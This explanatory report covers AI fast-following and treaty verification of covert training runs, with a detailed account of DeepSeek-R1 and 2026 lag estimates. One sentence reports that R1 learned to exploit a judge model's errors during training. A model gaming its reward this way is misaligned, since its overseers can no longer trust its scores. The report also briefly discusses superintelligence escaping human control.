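# Fast-following in AI: whether quick catch-up undercuts a first-mover advantage, and what that means for detecting secret training runs

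## What does it mean to say that the first country to build advanced AI keeps its lead?

Fast-following in artificial intelligence (AI) means reaching a capability soon after the leader, usually at lower cost, by drawing on what the leader has shown or released. It matters for arms control because some writers on AI policy hold that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will keep its lead for good. If they are right, those enforcing an agreement to limit AI would have to catch every secret attempt to break it. But recent events suggest that leads are short. In January 2025, for example, a Chinese developer released DeepSeek-R1, a model it reportedly built for a fraction of what American rivals had spent.

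In this report, the frontier means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, and the public frontier means the most capable models that developers have released. The lag is how long a follower takes to reach a measured capability after the leader has reached it.

### Training, and what a limit on it would have to check

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing nodes, and the strengths of the connections between them are its weights, or parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, developers train a model by running large amounts of text, images or other data through the network. Each time the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Developers do not write the finished model's rules by hand.

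Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Leading systems are expensive because they need a lot of compute, as well as data and specialised staff. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Since early 2025, more of the improvement in models has come from post-training, which refines a model after the first large training run, and from extra computation when the model is used.

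Some developers keep their model's weights (its trained parameters) private and sell access to the model, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and a follower who starts from one skips the most expensive part of the work.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed ceiling. To enforce these limits, the parties would have to locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and check whether the chips at a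 given site are running old models or training new ones. Nobody could hold more computing power outside monitored sites than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a set that cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

The plan centres on chips because they are physical objects. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that inspectors can place controls on hardware more easily than on data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. They use "verification" to mean any process that lets member states assess each other's compliance. They compare states without it to players in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but don't, because neither can rely on the other.

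The parties to an agreement must inspect declared data centres and also satisfy themselves that no undeclared ones exist, which is harder. For the második task, Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies, supply-chain records, power consumption, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. These methods are meant to find covert training runs, which one party hides from the others although the agreement forbids them or requires their declaration. How hard the parties must look depends on what a party could gain from such a run.

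### First-mover advantage

Business scholars have debated for decades how much a company gains by entering a market first. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery popularised the term "first-mover advantage" in their research review *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). They traced the advantage to three sources: a pioneer may hold a technological lead through experience or patents, it may take scarce assets before others do, and its customers may face costs if they switch to a later brand. Late entrants also have advantages. They can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, wait until technical and commercial uncertainties have cleared, enter when the technology changes, and exploit the pioneer's inertia.

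Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* defines the term as the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early. In AI, the equivalent is the benefit of reaching a capability first. The advantage is durable if it lasts after rivals reach the same capability.

EMI, a British company better known for phonograph records, is the standard example of a pioneer that lost its lead. It developed the CT scanner from research by its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* records that EMI lost its market leadership within six years and had left the business by the eighth. The American firm Technicare had taken the lead by 1978, and General Electric soon overtook it, according to *Appropriability and Firm Strategy*. EMI lacked what Teece calls complementary assets, such as manufacturing capacity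 and after-sales support, without which an invention earns little.

Imitators have also become quicker. In a later survey, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major product innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86. They also cite the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost. Knowledge leaks out through routes such as staff changing jobs, research publications and reverse engineering.

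The same survey contains two cases in which going first did bring an advantage. Money market mutual funds are very easy to copy, yet the first firm to offer a given type held an average market share of 29.2 percent, against 19.2 percent for the second and 5.7 percent for the third. In memory chips, Samsung briefly had little competition and high profits at the start of each product generation. It spent those profits on being first with the next generation, so it stayed ahead even though its rivals caught up on each chip.

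It is unclear how much such cases show, because researchers have never agreed on what counts as a first mover. Pioneers that failed early tend to be missing from the data, so surviving followers get counted as pioneers. Lieberman concludes in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* that first movers on balance "don't do well", though being first is better in some circumstances. AI may be one of the exceptions. The historian Margaret O'Mara, interviewed for Marketplace's *Will DeepSeek disrupt American AI's first-mover advantage?* (2025), observed that AI's first movers have needed the capital and data centres of the largest technology companies, which earlier pioneers such as the browser maker Netscape did not. Competition between states also differs in kind from competition between firms. A firm that falls behind loses sales,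 but the law stops the winner from wrecking its laboratories, whereas a state has much weaker protection against another state.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The claim about countries is therefore stronger than anything in the business literature. The lead it describes is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. For rival states, this means a lead large enough for one state to dominate all its rivals and prevent them from catching up.

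Bostrom's argument depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next. According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) chapter summary for a reading group, he found that leading technological projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. He thinks whether such a short lead matters depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. If progress accelerates steeply enough, a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the leader completes the takeoff. In a dissent included in the same summary, AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that new technologies usually spread throughout the world, and that anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

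A country may also have the means to dominate and not use them. Pimpale, in the blog series *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes calling an advantage decisive only if its holder has both the ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. His historical parallel is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Senior officers argued for a preventive war, but President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths. The Soviet Union then acquired bombers and later missiles, which ended the opportunity. By Pimpale's definition, the American lead was not decisive, although it lasted for years.

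### Three claims in one

"An AI lead is decisive" therefore bundles together three separate claims:

- (a) Rivals cannot reach the same capability soon.
- (b) A leader can turn a temporary lead into lasting power.
- (c) Even a lead of weeks or months is long enough to do so.

Two quantities distinguish these claims. Let *L* be the lag, and let *T* be the time a leader needs to turn its lead into power that rivals can no longer undo. Claim (a) is that *L* is long. Claim (b) is that *T* is finite, meaning that a leader can gain such power at all. Claim (c) is that *T* is very short, a matter of weeks or months. If a leader is willing to act, its lead is decisive whenever *T* is smaller than *L*.

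Fast-following is evidence about *L*. When a second developer matches a model some months after its release, we learn that rivals can reach the same capability soon, which counts directly against (a). We learn nothing about *T*, because no one involved was trying to turn a lead into permanent power over other states. The business cases show that *L* and *T* can vary independently. Samsung kept its position even though rivals could match each of its chips, while EMI had a real head start and could not use it.

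Short lags do make the overall case harder to sustain. A country with a two-year lead has time for a plan that takes eighteen months, but a country with a three-month lead doesn't. Someone who accepts that followers are quick can still believe in decisive leads without contradicting the evidence, but has to defend (c), the most demanding of the three claims. The lags on record come from commercial competition, in which the leader sold its product and left its followers free to work. A leader that used its AI to disrupt a rival's data centres would lengthen *L*.

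### Why the belief matters to an agreement

A state that believes a lead is decisive will accept less risk of undetected cheating. Suppose an agreement is worth *B* to the state, an undetected covert run by a rival would do it *H* in harm, and the chance of such a run is *p*. The agreement is worth having only if *pH* is smaller than *B*, so the largest risk the state can accept is *B/H*. If the harm is ten times the benefit, it can accept a 10 percent chance of being cheated. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, the figure is 0.1 percent, and if the harm is permanent subjection to a rival, hardly any chance is small enough. The same belief also raises *p*, because it gives every party more reason to cheat.

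Some people want strict verification because they expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to escape human control whoever builds it. Scher and colleagues want a halt for this reason. They do not believe in long leads, since they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. On their view, *H* is enormous even if the cheater gains nothing. Evidence about lags would matter to someone who holds this view only if it showed that more actors might build superintelligence.

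### Two inferences from quick catch-up

For those whose worry is national advantage, the evidence of short lags points in two directions.

If rivals can catch up quickly, a secret training run may gain little. Suppose a party to an agreement trains a forbidden model and its rivals miss it. If they could match the model within a few months of learning about it, the cheater would gain only a few months' lead and would risk exposure and retaliation. Verification could then be adequate without catching every run, where "adequate" means detecting a violation that matters in time to deny the violator its benefit. This reasoning assumes that the honest parties would find out, that they would have the chips and staff to respond, and that a few months are too short to do lasting damage. Fast-following does not establish the last assumption, which is the denial of (c).

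The other is that a rival can appear at the frontier without warning. Whatever makes catching up quick and cheap for a company does the same for a state that means to cheat. The state needs fewer chips, and others have less time to notice them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) forecasts that progress in algorithms will probably allow dangerous training runs on ever smaller amounts of compute. Bostrom had already warned that authorities might easily monitor very large projects but still fail to trace small ones designed to be secret from the outset. The danger is breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability before others can respond.

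The two inferences are compatible because they assume different followers. In the reassuring one, the cheater is ahead and the honest states catch up. In the alarming one, the cheater starts behind and catches up with everyone else, which only brings it level. To gain an advantage, it must then advance the frontier itself, with no one left to copy, or continue past a frontier that the others have agreed not to cross.

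## What did the release of DeepSeek-R1 show in January 2025?

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of fast-following in AI. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released a model that roughly matched one from OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI had first shown what such a model could do only four months earlier. The release bears directly on claim (a), that rivals cannot reach a leader's capability soon. People also drew conclusions about costs, chip controls and China's standing, some of which rest on a misread figure.

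### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, a reasoning model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Rivals could learn from the announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that OpenAI had produced this skill with reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that rewards good outputs. They could also learn that o1's scores kept rising with more of this training and with more computation while answering. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

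DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary chat model, in December 2024. Its developers compared it with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of V3's training run at about $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, an open-weight model built on V3. DeepSeek described the method in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

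A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a commentary on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the fall at 17 percent. Investors apparently reasoned that if good models need few chips, Nvidia will sell fewer. But the $5.6 million figure was for V3 and had already been public for a month. The January paper on R1 gave no cost or hardware figures, as heise online's *Deepseek-R1* points out.

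### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the version of V3 produced by its first large training run on text. It first used V3-Base to make an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek gave the model questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check, and had it write 16 attempts at each. The program compared mathematical results with the known answers and ran code against test cases. It awarded points for correctness and for following a set format, with the reasoning before the answer.

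The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then compared each attempt with its group. If *r* is the reward for one attempt, its advantage *A* is

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns one point, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. It also limits the size of each adjustment so that one batch of questions cannot distort the model. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network of similar size to predict rewards. Using the group average instead saves the compute that network would need.

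Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with multiple attempts at each question, for a total of more than five million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. During training, its answers grew longer and it rechecked its own work more often. DeepSeek had given it no worked examples at this stage, but the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code from the web, including pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

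R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and wrote poorly on anything but technical problems. DeepSeek therefore made R1 itself from V3-Base in four stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. They ran reinforcement learning again and added a reward for staying in one language.
3. They had the resulting model answer many questions, kept about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, added 200,000 samples on other subjects such as writing, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
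4. A last round of reinforcement learning used both checkable problems and separate models that scored answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The later stages added little on AIME, where R1 finished at 79.8 percent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model answers everyday requests, they raised the score from 24.7 to 87.6. The simple recipe was therefore enough to produce most of R1's mathematical ability, and the later stages made the model a usable product. Programming is an exception, because R1's rating in coding contests was far above R1-Zero's.

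Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. They attribute the result to hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers, and enough compute. They concede that the method is much harder to apply where no program can check the answer, as in writing. When they relied for too long on a model to judge answers, R1 began to exploit the judge's errors.

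### R1's scores beside o1's

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the model with V3 and the 17 December 2024 version of o1. Figures are percentages except for Codeforces, which uses a chess-style rating.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
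| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 roughly equalled o1 in mathematics and contest-style programming. It trailed o1 in graduate-level science and code editing, and by a wide margin in factual recall. The lag therefore depends on the test. R1 easily beat the 44.6 percent that OpenAI had reported in September 2024 for o1-preview on AIME, a mathematics test, but scored slightly below o1-preview's 73.3 percent on GPQA, a science test. That September, OpenAI had also published results for the full o1, months before releasing it, and these were already close to R1's.

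DeepSeek ran the tests on its own model and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. It also admits that its filters could not remove paraphrased test questions from the training data. Two other results make it unlikely that R1 had merely memorised answers. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff for V3's training data, R1 scored 78.8 percent against V3's 43.2. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the 24 January 2025 ranking adjusted for writing style.

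### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated the famous figure of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 for each of the 2.788 million GPU-hours it used. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. Nearly all of the total, $5.328 million, was for the first large run over 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The rest was for teaching the model to handle longer documents and for post-training.

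The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the sum leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It counts only chip-hours, so it also excludes salaries and the purchase of hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market. At roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of that size would cost about $64 million. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that Bank of America considered the claim "misleading" because it omitted research and experiments. That is a fair objection to how people used the number, though DeepSeek had disclosed the omission.

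The omitted part is probably larger than the included part. Most of the compute that AI companies buy goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

Training R1 itself took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate, which DeepSeek first disclosed with the *Nature* paper. R1-Zero accounts for 101,000 of those hours, R1 for 41,000, and the fine-tuning data for 5,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* makes clear that the $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, though some headlines gave it as the cost of R1. The two sums total $5.87 million, and the base model accounts for 95 percent of the chip time.

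Some commentators doubted that DeepSeek had reported its chip-hours honestly. The figure can be roughly checked, because training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, because it is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into parts of which only a few work on each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do this in the reported chip-hours, each chip had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second, which is plausible for an H800. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to reach similar estimates of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. So the reported run could have produced V3, but these calculations cannot rule out other runs that DeepSeek did not disclose.

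The same arithmetic explains most of V3's low cost. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with similar or lower scores. Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, eleven times as many as V3, on better chips. It also uses eleven times as many parameters on every token (all 405 billion), and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text.

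How R1's training compute compares with o1's is much less certain, because OpenAI has published no figures. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute, and nobody outside the company can confirm either assumption. If the figure is right, DeepSeek trained its final model with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1. This fraction can't be compared directly with Mansfield's finding that imitators of patented products spent 65 percent of the pioneer's cost, because Mansfield counted the whole cost of imitation, which nobody knows for R1.

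The cost gap between DeepSeek and its rivals is smaller when both sides count the same expenses. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 cost perhaps a fifth as much. Ratios of fifty or a hundred come from dividing a rival's whole development budget by the cost of DeepSeek's final run alone.

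### A "Sputnik moment"?

R1 reproduced something that an American company was already selling, and the surprise was how close behind DeepSeek was. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the satellite with which the Soviet Union surprised the United States in 1957. The alarm was similar, but the Soviet Union was the first country to put a satellite into orbit.

Later results suggest that R1 did not mark the moment when China took the lead. In April 2026, Epoch AI found Chinese models still behind the American frontier on its combined index of benchmark scores, by a margin that had not changed much. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may really be growing.

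### Did the chip controls fail?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Two days after Nvidia's fall, the Brookings Institution commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow, because scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently.

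V3's design supports part of this. Its designers reduced the memory the model needs, did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data. The last measure was especially useful on the H800, which exchanges data more slowly than the H100. But efficient methods also help companies with plenty of chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so its American rivals could use them on more hardware.

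R1 was also a weak test of the export controls as they stood in 2025. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until the American government banned them in 2023. A ban on new sales doesn't affect chips a company already owns, so its effect should appear only when the next models need more chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's chief executive had said the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money.

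Events since then suggest that the controls slow Chinese developers without stopping them. Epoch AI lists the controls among the main reasons why the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, though Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them through foreign data centres. Such controls may lengthen the lag, *L*, but R1 is good evidence that they cannot make it indefinite. R1 also matters to arms-control inspectors because its reasoning stage was far smaller than the training of V3, its base model. The cluster that trained V3 had 128 times as many chips as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored sites. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero and R1 on 512 chips in about twelve days, using roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips worked at V3's rate. The draft treaty would require approval for a run of that size but would not ban it,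 and anyone can now download the base model.

### A normal point on a falling cost curve

Amodei gave the most detailed contemporary argument that nothing extraordinary had happened. He argued that better designs and better use of hardware continually lower the cost of reaching a given level of capability. DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older for much less money, and he thought someone was bound to do so at about that time. In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company had done it first. Amodei had an interest in the argument because he headed a competitor and had recently called for stricter export controls, but it is consistent with the evidence on cost. V3 fits the usual relation between compute and size, and DeepSeek had tried out its main design features in an earlier model, V2.

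Amodei's account also explains why Nvidia's investors were too pessimistic. If each dollar of compute buys more capability, a company can spend less to get the same capability, or spend as much as before and get a better model. The large American companies chose to spend more. Epoch AI describes their current data-centre construction as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks.

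His forecast about reasoning models has held up less well. He wrote that the field had reached a "crossover point" at which several companies could "temporarily" produce good ones, and that this would quickly end as the leaders spent more on reasoning training. The premise was sound, since R1's reasoning stage took only 5 percent as many GPU-hours as V3, and many companies can use a technique that needs so little compute. But more than a year later, the followers had not fallen further behind. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI described the capability gap between American and Chinese models as roughly stable, though it said the gap could still widen if the difference in compute grows or if the leading companies use their best models to speed up their own research.

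### A follower that needs a leader

Another explanation is that DeepSeek was quick and cheap because OpenAI had gone first. A follower does not have to pay for the leader's failed experiments. It also knows the goal is attainable, which makes it easier to commit staff and chips. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, and notes that several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. If they all depended on OpenAI's example, these advantages could not have put them ahead of OpenAI.

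R1's release is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning worked and that longer reasoning helped, and DeepSeek's paper cites that work. But DeepSeek developed its own learning algorithm in early 2024, before o1. Several companies might also have developed reasoning models at about the same time because base models had become good enough to solve some hard problems, and reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward. The release dates don't distinguish between these explanations or show when the work began. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024 mentions that V3 had already learned from a model in the R1 series, so DeepSeek had a working reasoning model weeks before it released R1.

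OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had depended on its work more directly, by training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denies this. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested the recipe worked well enough without such outputs.

Others have since followed DeepSeek. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told the same magazine that almost all the reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. The Chinese company Baidu, which had kept its models closed, cited DeepSeek when it released one with open weights. The distinction between leaders and followers is therefore less clear than this reading suggests. Even so, Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google, which have much more compute, with the largest advances,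 including the first reasoning models.

### How much one case can show

DeepSeek-R1 showed that the first company to build a reasoning model would not keep it to itself for years. DeepSeek had fewer and weaker chips than OpenAI, but it matched o1 on mathematics and contest-style programming four months after o1's release, even though OpenAI had withheld its algorithm and the model's reasoning. The true interval may have been longer, since OpenAI must have had o1 working for some time before September 2024, but nothing suggests it was years.

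R1 is much weaker evidence about lags in general. It became famous because it succeeded, and looking only at famous cases leaves out the followers that failed, just as the business studies tended to leave out the pioneers that failed. The capability was also unusually easy to copy. Programs could check the answers, and the extra training was small compared with training the base model, which DeepSeek already had. A capability that required ten times as much compute from the start would have been a harder test for a company short of chips. Epoch AI doubts that efficiency, imitation and training on rivals' outputs together can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, although it calls its evidence limited.

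DeepSeek showed that it could reproduce what OpenAI had already done, at lower cost, but R1 doesn't indicate who will reach the next capability first. To lead, DeepSeek would have had to find something no one had yet demonstrated and pay for the experiments that its $5.6 million figure excluded.

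## How far behind the leaders are the followers now?

Since R1's release, several organisations have measured the lag across many models, and most of their 2026 estimates put the best open-weight and Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. So among released models, nobody has a lead of several years. But a lag in months doesn't measure how much more capable the leader is, and the capability gap can grow while the lag shrinks.

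### Months and points

Epoch AI bases its estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The index uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students. It estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark by finding the values that best fit all the known results. Epoch AI can therefore compare models that have not all been tested on the same benchmarks.

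If you plot the scores of the best closed model and the best open-weight model over time, the horizontal distance between the two lines is the lag, *L*, the number of months since the best closed model first reached the open-weight model's current score. The vertical distance is the difference in points on a given day.

On 23 April 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 points in Epoch AI's data. The best open-weight model at the time was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 151.6 points, so the vertical gap was 7.8 points. The frontier had passed 151.6 points on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The horizontal gap was therefore five months.

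A follower's lag in months and its gap in points can move in opposite directions because the frontier does not rise at a steady rate. In May 2024 DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. The leaders had improved so little since GPT-4 that, on the scores Epoch AI published in October 2025, DeepSeek-V2 was only about 3 points behind the newest American model, GPT-4o. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were on average only four months behind, but the gap had grown to 8 points.

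The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. Its 2026 estimate uses a lenient threshold, under which an open-weight model has caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher actual score, the average lag would rise from four months to six. The 8-point gap fits the six-month figure better, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

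### The main estimates

The regular estimates come from Epoch AI and two government institutes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is a running list of its findings. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later open-weight model from the company formerly called Zhipu AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skill.

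| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2023 | 3.5 months on average (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Undated, data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
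| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's first two averages cover almost the same years, yet one is twice the other. Part of the reason is that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model in mid-2024, which lowers the average for open-weight models but not for Chinese ones. The comparison of countries also uses a different rule, treating two models as equal only if they are within one point of each other. The distinction between open-weight and Chinese models matters less today because, as Epoch AI notes, nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and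 the American frontier models are closed.

The hacking results suggest that the lag is longer for longer tasks. AISI gave the models 70 short problems, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which took 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short problems. It also warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking skill that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

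### Why a gap of 3 percent can mean five months

China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, has put the gap between the two countries at 3 percent. That figure compares scores, so it means little unless the reader knows the scale used.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Claude Fable 5, an American model released five weeks earlier, scores about 160. Kimi K3's score is therefore 2.8 percent lower, but scaling01 also finds that it matches the American frontier of 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The percentage depends on where the scale begins, which is arbitrary for ECI. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would become 7.5 percent, even though the models would be the same.

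Easy tests also make gaps look small. In CAISI's tests of April 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics competitions for school students, and the American model GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. Neither had much room to do better. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, DeepSeek scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78. The two models' average scores will differ by a few percent if the average includes enough tests that both have nearly mastered.

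CAISI corrects for this with a simple form of item response theory. If *θ* is a model's ability and *δ* is the difficulty of a task, the probability *p* that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

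### Public tests and private tests

The choice of tests affects the measured lag more than anything else. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of which are not public, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

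Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But on PortBench, a private benchmark written by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60 percent.

One comparison of 17 benchmarks also found a larger gap on private tests, with open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can practise on a public test, and its questions can end up in the training data by accident. All developers are tempted to tune their models for public benchmarks, but Epoch AI thinks it plausible that those who release open-weight models do so more, and says its own index may understate the gap for this reason.

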